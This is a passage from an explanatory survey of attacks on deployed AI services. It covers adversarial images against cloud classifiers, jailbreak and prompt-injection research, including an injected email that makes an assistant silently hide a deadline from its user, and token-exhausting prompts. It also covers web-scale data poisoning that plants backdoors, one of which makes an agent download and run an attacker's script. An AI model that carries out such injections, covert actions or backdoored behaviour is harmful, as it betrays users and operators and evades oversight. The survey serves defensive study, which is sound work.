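With the limit raised to 0.1, DPAttack succeeded at least 97% of the time on every service, using an average of 16 queries. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 20 queries would cost about five cents. Newer systems are also inexpensive to query. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) puts the cost of 121 image queries to current multimodal assistants at 15 to 21 cents.

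These results do not mean that 20 queries would get a violent picture onto the forum. A general labelling service chooses among thousands of labels, many of them similar, and the test counted any wrong label as a success. The forum's classifier has few categories, and the attacker needs a specific one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks are inherently harder and suggest how future work might adapt their method.

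The best evidence on moderation dates from 2019. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues attacked commercial detectors of violence, pornography and politicians' faces on platforms run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. Attacks based on image processing succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and attacks that first located the parts of the picture that carried its meaning succeeded over 90% of the time. These rates show that commercial moderation was no harder to fool than ordinary labelling, but they may no longer hold, because the providers have had seven years to replace those models.

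An attacker can also use a moderation classifier for a purpose its owner never intended. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, searched for changes to face photographs that would make a sexual-content detector respond differently to different demographic groups. They then used its responses to sort people by group. This is misuse of the service rather than evasion, because the attacker isn't trying to get a forbidden picture past the detector.

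### Defences and their known answers

Hiding the confidence scores once made attacks require many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the same classifier with different amounts of information. The median number of queries was 11,550 with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone. Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that hiding scores has since lost most of its effect against untargeted attacks. It never protected against transfer attacks, because they don't need the scores.

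A provider can instead make the answers slightly random, which Brendel and colleagues expected to spoil estimates based on scores. Liu and colleagues tried DPAttack against two defences of this kind and fooled the classifier on every picture, using an average of 20 queries against one and 29 against the other. But they changed the pictures more than in the tests on commercial services, so randomness may still force an attacker to make more visible changes.

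Rate limits work well against the older methods. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, a single naive gradient estimate would take 301 days. But the same cap would allow 50 attacks a day if each used 20 queries, and a lower cap would soon interfere with honest customers' use.

Unlike the provider, the forum can suspend members whose uploads it keeps blocking. A blocked picture is then much worse for the attacker than one that appears. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) presents attacks designed for this situation. The method adjusts the mix of blocked and accepted queries to minimise the total harm to the attacker, and it improved on earlier attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

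Query monitoring looks for the many near-identical pictures that most of these searches produce. A system called Blacklight computes a short fingerprint of each incoming picture and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match. Liu and colleagues tested it against six earlier label-only attacks, and it caught five of them every time and the sixth 95% of the time. It also caught the adaptive version of DPAttack in 76.5% of cases, but detection fell to zero when the researchers added random noise to each query. With at most 100 queries, the noisy version succeeded on 43% of pictures, compared with 48% on the same model without Blacklight.

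*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also reports that a modified Boundary Attack got past Blacklight. It describes another kind of monitoring, which flags accounts that send many pictures whose two most likely labels are almost tied. An attacker that close to the boundary may already be near success.

Monitoring can also produce false alarms, since stills from a security camera are nearly identical too. The forum sends all its members' pictures to the provider through one account, so blocking that account would punish the forum rather than the attacker. Transfer attacks can avoid monitoring altogether, because the attacker searches on a surrogate and may send the target only the finished picture.

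In adversarial training, the provider generates adversarial samples while training the model and teaches it to label them correctly. Some defenders also generate samples on several surrogate models, and Brendel and colleagues report that this did very well against the attacks entered in a 2017 competition. The protection weakens as the attacker makes larger changes to the picture. Liu and colleagues attacked a model trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.031. Their adaptive attack succeeded on 27% of pictures with a limit of 0.03, 48.5% with 0.05 and 86.5% with 0.1. An attacker who can accept a slightly grainier picture can therefore overcome much of the defence.

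Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the label. The most widely used method for large models is randomised smoothing. The provider adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability *p* and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the result:

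*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. An attacker can make a change larger than this. Moving all 150,528 values by 0.05, which the tests on commercial services allowed, produces an L2 change of 19.4, about 60 times the radius. Adding more noise would increase the guaranteed radius but make the pictures harder to classify. The provider already has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each query.

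## How do adversarial inputs work against language models behind an API?

Misleading a language model is also a search problem, but text is harder to search than images. An attacker can raise a pixel's value by 5% but can only replace a token with a different token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, and changing one token can make the model answer a request it had refused or produce nonsense instead of an answer.

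Gradients are less useful for attacks on text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone with the model's weights can use gradients to compute how an embedding should change to make a particular reply more likely, but the changed embedding almost never belongs to a real token, and the nearest real token may have a very different effect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly.

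In other ways, text gives the attacker more freedom. A doctored picture must still look like the original, but someone typing into their own account can write anything at any length. Because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream, attackers can also imitate the more trusted parts of that stream, such as the system prompt or the model's own reasoning.

Success is harder to define, too. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but someone has to decide whether a written reply is harmful. Researchers usually leave this to another language model, the judge, which gives a reply *y* to a forbidden request *b* a score *h*(*b*, *y*) between 0 and 1. The target chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt *p* may get a refusal once and a full answer the next time. The attacker therefore wants the prompt with the highest average score:

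maximise E[*h*(*b*, *y*)], where *y* is a random reply to *p*

Automated judges make mistakes, and an attack that optimises a judge's score will also exploit those mistakes. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues checked a sample of replies that a judge had scored as harmful. They found that automated judging can overstate the success rate by up to 213%, so a reported rate can be about three times the true one.

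### Attackers and victims

| Input | Who writes it | Who suffers | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Third parties, and the provider's reputation | Material the provider trained the model to refuse |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator, such as the shop | The system prompt, or behaviour the operator ruled out |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who controls a document, web page or email | The user or the operator | Data, money or actions, using the victim's permissions |
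| Resource-exhausting input | A customer, or an outsider using an operator's application | The provider, its other customers, and whoever pays the bill | Disruption, or costs for a rival |

A provider can suspend the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. Suspension does not work against an indirect injection, because the account involved belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

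The victim may not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile email among them gets the assistant to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The application may keep a log of everything the assistant did, but these logs are too long for most people to check.

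### How attackers find inputs that work

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG, an automated method for finding jailbreaks. It used the gradients of open models to choose a short string of tokens, often gibberish. Appending this string to a forbidden request made a model more likely to comply. Some of these suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have.

GCG is now mainly of historical interest. Nasr and colleagues note that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one 20-token suffix. Limbach and colleagues ran it with full access to the weights and jailbroke a small open model on 85% of requests, but it failed on every request against a model trained to resist jailbreaks. A later method, which trains a model to write such suffixes and then reuses them on other targets, never succeeded on more than 25% of requests in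 the same tests.

Most newer methods need only the target's replies. Nasr and colleagues describe nearly all of them as a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores the results, selects the best and updates how it proposes new ones. In a genetic search, a second language model rewrites the most promising candidates. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights of the proposing model, so it gets better at writing attacks. People who attack models by hand follow much the same loop.

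Limbach and colleagues trained an attacker model by having it write many short prompts for each forbidden request. The target model answered them, and a judge scored the answers. Training then shifted the attacker toward prompts like the high-scoring ones and away from those like the low-scoring ones. After several rounds, it could write attacks for requests and models not used in training, so most of the work has to be done only once.

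They then tested it on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose provider also runs an undisclosed content filter. Each method had 128 attempts at each request, and any reply that the judge scored above 0.8 counted as a success. Two earlier methods succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5% of the requests. The new attacker succeeded on 85% when trained on GLM itself and 92.5% when trained on an open model from the Qwen family. Correcting for the judge's mistakes lowered the new attacker's success rate, but it remained high.

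The researchers had planned to include OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though it had granted them access for this kind of testing. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons. The 92.5% figure is therefore evidence about one low-cost service that is less closely watched than those of the market leaders.

Despite the success of the Qwen-trained attacker, an individual text that works on an open model may not work on a closed one. It depends on which model the attacker practices on. Dziemian and colleagues collected prompt injections that had worked on at least one of 13 models and tried them on the others. None of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the group, while injections that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other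 models. A trained attacker has an advantage because it can write 128 different texts instead of reusing one. But Limbach and colleagues found that it also did worse when the model it had trained on was much easier or much harder to break than the target.

### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of defences have often tested them on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, each with a method suited to it. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The table shows ten of the 12.

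| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a system prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known prompt injections | 96% |
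| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Another defence, StruQ, failed in every case they tried. The last, Data Sentinel, has the model repeat a secret word to check that the input has not redirected it, and they bypassed that too.

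The winning texts show why the old tests were misleading. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. The attack instead presented the harmful action as a step needed to complete the request, so repeating the request didn't stop it. Many of the texts that got past classifiers looked like routine office notes, so a classifier strict enough to block them would also block many real ones.

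Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search against the classifiers used the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real service might hide. The results don't depend entirely on these advantages, because the researchers also held a contest in which over 500 participants had only limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together broke every one, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

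The percentages depend on the test. Limbach and colleagues used different requests and a stricter threshold for harm, and they broke a model protected by Circuit Breakers on 62% of one set of requests and 72% of another, rather than 100%.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

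*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance. A model that resists 99% of attempts can therefore still be a poor barrier to someone who can spend a few hours retrying.

Attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are much harder to get through than others. If 100 forbidden requests each have a 1% chance of success on every attempt, about 63 of them will have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts each. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the success rate on the first attempt is also 1%, but the total after 100 attempts each is still one.

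Real results fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the tenth, so some scenarios evidently resisted almost every attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, it was zero even without them.

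The largest public tests have been competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. In a benchmark built from the competition's attacks, the success rate against most models came close to 100% within ten queries.

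Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition that covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, without knowing which model was which. To succeed, an attempt normally had to trigger a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the assistant's final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

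Counted by scenario instead of by attempt, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%) and against Gemini in all 37. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

These rates overstate what an ordinary attacker could expect from a single attempt. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew which action to aim for. Someone who plants text on a web page usually has to guess both. But an attacker can target many assistants at once. An email with a 0.5% chance of success, sent to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, would succeed about 50 times.

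Newer models resist prompt injection better, although their developers report the results in different ways. Anthropic stated in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the 2026 competition. Digital Applied (2026), summarising that card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on the related Claude Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the attacker would fail in more than 99% of scenarios.

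Developers' test results also vary with the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks made directly through chat and a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content. A provider that publishes only the chat figure omits the attacks that matter most for agents.

### Inputs that use up computing power

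Some attackers send inputs designed to make the model's reply as long as possible. A language model processes its whole input in one pass but needs another pass for every token it generates, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the reply. An attacker can therefore use a lot of the provider's computing time with little effort by sending a short question that has a very long answer.

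Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for such questions using only the length of each reply as feedback. Their program represents a 20-token prompt as a short list of numbers, turns the list into words using an open model's embeddings, and sends the words to the target model. It then shifts its search towards lists that produced longer replies. The prompts don't have to make sense. The search found inputs that produced over 4,000 tokens of output on each of eight models. Finding one cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for one of OpenAI's models.

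Li and colleagues measured the damage by attacking their own servers. One server ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards and received ten hostile prompts a minute, a rate that many providers allow. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so unfinished requests piled up. After eight minutes and 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and requests began to fail. In the worst case, throughput fell to 1% of normal.

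That result came from four graphics cards, and a major provider has far more, so it does not show that one account could slow down such a provider. Li and colleagues sent commercial services only a few trial queries, to avoid disrupting them. A large attack would need many accounts, and the attacker would share the cost because most customers pay for the tokens they receive.

An operator's application is a more promising target because the operator, not the attacker, pays for the output. If a shopper sends such prompts to a shop's assistant ten times a minute for a day, the assistant generates 14,400 replies. At 4,096 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the price Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the shop's bill is about $590.

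Capping the length of replies worked poorly. With a cap of 256 tokens, the attack still slowed the test server. A cap of 128 stopped the attack but would make the service nearly useless. Software that looked for repetitive output failed after a few dozen prompts, because the long replies repeated ideas more than exact words. The most effective defence was a scheduler that gives each request a fixed number of tokens and then sends it to the back of the queue. It kept the service running against a single attacker but delayed honest customers who needed long answers, and several attackers could still fill the queue.

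The prompts also transferred poorly. Those made for one model based on Llama produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They worked better on models trained on the same set of DeepSeek R1's answers, which suggests that the weakness came from this later training rather than the underlying model.

### Filters, training and permissions

Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs are the easiest defence to add because the provider doesn't have to change the model. They also make attacks harder. When Limbach and colleagues added one to the model protected by Circuit Breakers, their attacker's success rate fell from 62% to 35%, and the best earlier method's rate fell from 32% to 13%. Nasr and colleagues broke every classifier they tried but still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

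The failure rates of two layers of defense can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. In that case, a model that refuses 90% of attacks and a classifier that catches 90% would together let through only 1%. But an attacker who adapts will look for texts that get past both, so more may get through.

Layered safeguards protect a provider when one layer fails unexpectedly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that always refused them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would not have noticed the problem.

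An attack's success rate therefore depends on how a model is configured as well as on the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model sold under two names with different safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and later reviews suspicious activity as additional safeguards.

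A developer can also defend against prompt injection by training the model to rank instructions, so that the system prompt outranks the user's request and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. But the model has to infer a text's rank partly from the text itself. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the training-based defences by imitating system-level instructions.

Training still greatly affects how often attacks succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same set of successful injections against different models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than the model's general ability. Models' scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with their attack success rates (−0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

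Because no model resisted every injection, Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing the application so that a successful injection can do little harm. The shop could give its assistant access only to the orders of the customer who is asking, have it decide which actions to take before it reads any outside text, or require a person to approve refunds. These measures do not depend on the model recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the injection. They would not stop jailbreaks, where the harm usually lies in the reply itself.

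Restricting an agent makes it less useful, and some harmful actions look just like its ordinary work. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and the attacker needed only that permission to hide the contract deadline. Asking the user to approve every such change would prevent this, but it would be about as much work for the user as sorting the email themselves.

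## How can an outsider poison the data a provider trains on?

Unlike the attacks described so far, poisoning the pretraining data changes the provider's model. The attacker doesn't need an account with the provider, because much of that data comes from the public web. But the attacker controls only what appears on a web page. For the attack to work, a crawler has to copy the page, the provider's filters have to keep it, the model has to learn from it, and later training must not remove what it learned.

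### From a web page to a backdoor

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that programs called crawlers have copied in bulk. They reduce each page to plain text. They then use software to discard duplicates and pages that are in the wrong language or seem too short, too repetitive or badly written, and train on the rest.

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that text more probable, given the tokens before it. In symbols, it reduces the loss

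*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token *x*ₜ in the training text. Suppose an attacker plants documents in which nonsense always follows a certain made-up word. The training then raises the probability of nonsense after that word. Ordinary documents never contain the word, so training on them does little to lower that probability again. The model now has a backdoor, and the made-up word is its trigger.

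An attacker can bias a model without using a trigger. If they plant claims that one brand of kettle is better than another, the model may favour that brand whenever a shopper asks about kettles. But plenty of honest pages also compare kettles, and they counteract the planted claims.

Post-training, which the attacker doesn't control, may then overwrite the planted behaviour. A backdoor that survives does nothing until its trigger appears in the model's input.

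### Buying domains and timing edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this.

One way is to buy expired domains that a dataset links to. Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants to train on one has to download the pictures, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 408 million images.

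The researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests to them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they never served any pictures. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. An attacker cannot change the captions, so the researchers chose images whose existing captions suited the attack. The trained model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, a safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

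The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Developers normally train on the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the software copied it. The software works through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict within half an hour when it would copy a given article. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot, based on how quickly editors had undone past edits. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

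Editing Wikipedia is free but takes effort. The researchers calculated the 6.5% figure without making any edits, and they expected Wikipedia to block anyone who tried this on a large scale. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method and found none.

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, far more than most attackers could insert.

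Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

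They measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 200 means each token is as unpredictable as a pick from 200 equally likely ones. In these tests, a rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

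A second experiment used a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many of them the model had processed. The backdoor required more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of documents a model processes between updates to its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate updates.

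The likely reason why the count matters is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it barely dilutes the lesson. Poison meant to make a model worse in general is different. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with a share ε of corrupted tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law:

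Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

If the damage grew smoothly from zero, *a* would normally be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and training time. In any case, an attacker who wants general damage has to plant more poison as the dataset grows.

The 250 documents produced one very simple behaviour in models that had received no post-training. More complicated behaviour may need more examples, as *SilentCall* (2026) suggests for fine-tuning. It reports that the count mattered there too, but that a backdoor controlling an agent's actions never took hold with fewer than 750 examples.

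### Getting 250 documents into the training data

Wikipedia and old image lists make up a small part of modern training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated an attacker's chances of success from posting comments on ordinary websites. They simulated the comments on copies of pages from Common Crawl, then processed the pages with the published software used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

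| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---:|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each share applies to what is left after the step before. The last three multiply to about 5.5%, so the chance for a random page is

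0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents into the training data. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tries only pages with comments has a success rate of 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and needs about 6,300 pages. Also limiting the choice to English pages would reduce this to about 2,600, if the language filter removes only pages in other languages and the other rates stay the same.

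Automated software could post on this many pages, but these numbers leave out some obstacles. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without creating an account. With that restriction, the attacker choosing pages at random would need about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would also stop many comments, but the researchers did not post on real sites to measure how many. If site owners removed nine out of ten comments, the attacker who needed 6,300 pages would need 63,000.

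The two studies are also hard to combine because their poisoned texts differ in length. The average planted comment was 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the average poisoned document in the experiments by Souly and colleagues was 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain only about 3% as many tokens as 250 of those documents. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need 8,400 surviving comments, and would have to post on about 210,000 pages with comment sections.

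Graf and colleagues examined two other methods, and neither helped the attacker. Online advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they normally load in separate frames that the text extraction misses. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This makes sense if the filters judge the whole page, since one comment changes it very little.

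### A backdoor that runs commands

An agent poisoned to run an attacker's commands could give the attacker control of the user's computer, which is more serious than a model producing nonsense. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted this kind of backdoor through pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training data to turn them into agents that write terminal commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time without changing the model.

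One trigger tested was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, as in a prompt injection. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table shows the results after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

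| Model size | Ordinary path: one try | Ordinary path: within 32 tries | Rare string: one try | Rare string: within 32 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Counting success within 32 tries makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it overstates how well the rare string works in a single encounter. The successes must also have been concentrated on a few prompts, because 32 independent tries with a 1.8% chance each would succeed on about 44% of the prompts, not 10.5%.

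The wording of the poison made a large difference. One design planted fake conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other, which produced the figures in the table, planted ordinary-looking texts, such as manuals and change notes, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. With fake conversations, the largest model's success rate within 32 tries was only 3.2% for the ordinary path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues think that clean conversations in post-training can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief about which command a situation calls for.

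The triggers may not explain the whole gap between 92.7% and 10.5%, because they were tested on different kinds of request. The prompts with ordinary paths asked for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks and excluded download and installation requests. When they ran those tasks without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. They do not report the same check for set-up requests containing other paths, so some of the 92.7% may be due to the kind of request.

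The poisoned models otherwise performed normally. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so a provider checking only for lost ability would have seen nothing wrong.

### Comparing the doses

Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, but with only one training run for each. Their documents were about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as the 250 in the earlier study.

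In a third comparison, Graf and colleagues trained small models on text with planted questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model did so a little over half the time.

| Planted behaviour and model size | Poison tokens | All pretraining tokens | Effect |
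|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger, 13 billion (Souly) | 420,000 | 260 billion | Worked in every run, before any post-training |
| Company preference, 1.3 billion (Graf) | 520,000 | 52 billion | 11.2 points, or 2.3 after post-training |
| Command after a rare string, 4 billion (Hu) | 500,000 | 100 billion | 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries |
| Company preference, 1.3 billion (Graf) | 52 million | 52 billion | 19.0 points, or 2.6 after post-training |
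| Command after a rare string, 4 billion (Hu) | 100 million | 100 billion | 10.5% of prompts within 32 tries |
| Command after an ordinary path, 4 billion (Hu) | 100 million | 100 billion | 92.7% of prompts within 32 tries |

About half a million tokens was therefore enough for a reliable backdoor that produces nonsense, but an agent backdoor built with that many tokens rarely worked. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 of the short documents, or about 50,000 tokens, the backdoor never worked after post-training in any of five runs. This is consistent with the earlier result, because they used only an eighth as many tokens and the behaviour was harder to learn.

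The results at low doses are also erratic. The largest model reached 0.8% with 50,000 documents but 1.4% with 2,500. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in a smaller dataset. That is five times the average for models of the same size with ten times as many documents. The minimum dose for an agent backdoor will remain unknown until someone repeats these runs.

### Does post-training remove the poison?

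Post-training removed most of the planted company preference, especially in larger models. With 0.1% poison, the preference fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 in a model with 65 million parameters, and from 19.0 points to 2.6 in one with 1.3 billion. The remaining 2.6 points could be chance, because the test used 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies.

The agent backdoor, by contrast, grew stronger with model size, and post-training hardly weakened it. For the ordinary path at 4 billion parameters, success within 32 tries was 92.0% after the model had learned from example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. Before post-training it averaged only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format the test used.

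Model size can't explain this, since the two studies overlap at around one billion parameters. How varied the poison was may explain part of it. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so at the highest dose their largest model must have processed each one roughly 26,000 times. The 100 million tokens in the agent study were spread over about 500,000 different documents. A model can reduce its loss on 40 repeated texts by memorising them, but training on varied documents favours learning the general rule. The fake conversations in the agent study, which were closer in style to the planted questions and answers, also mostly failed to survive.

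Another possible explanation is that post-training contradicts some planted behaviours and never touches others. Conversation data teaches a model to give balanced answers, which works against a preference for Citroën. A clean set of terminal tasks has no examples that teach an agent what not to do when a path contains "anthropic". Similarly, when Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned model on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the success rate of its German backdoor fell almost to zero. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a provider who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot write such examples on purpose.

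Continuing to pretrain on clean data also weakens a backdoor, but slowly. The German backdoor faded over 1,700 or more further training steps without disappearing. Poisoned documents may therefore do less harm early in training than near the end.

### Keeping poison out of the data

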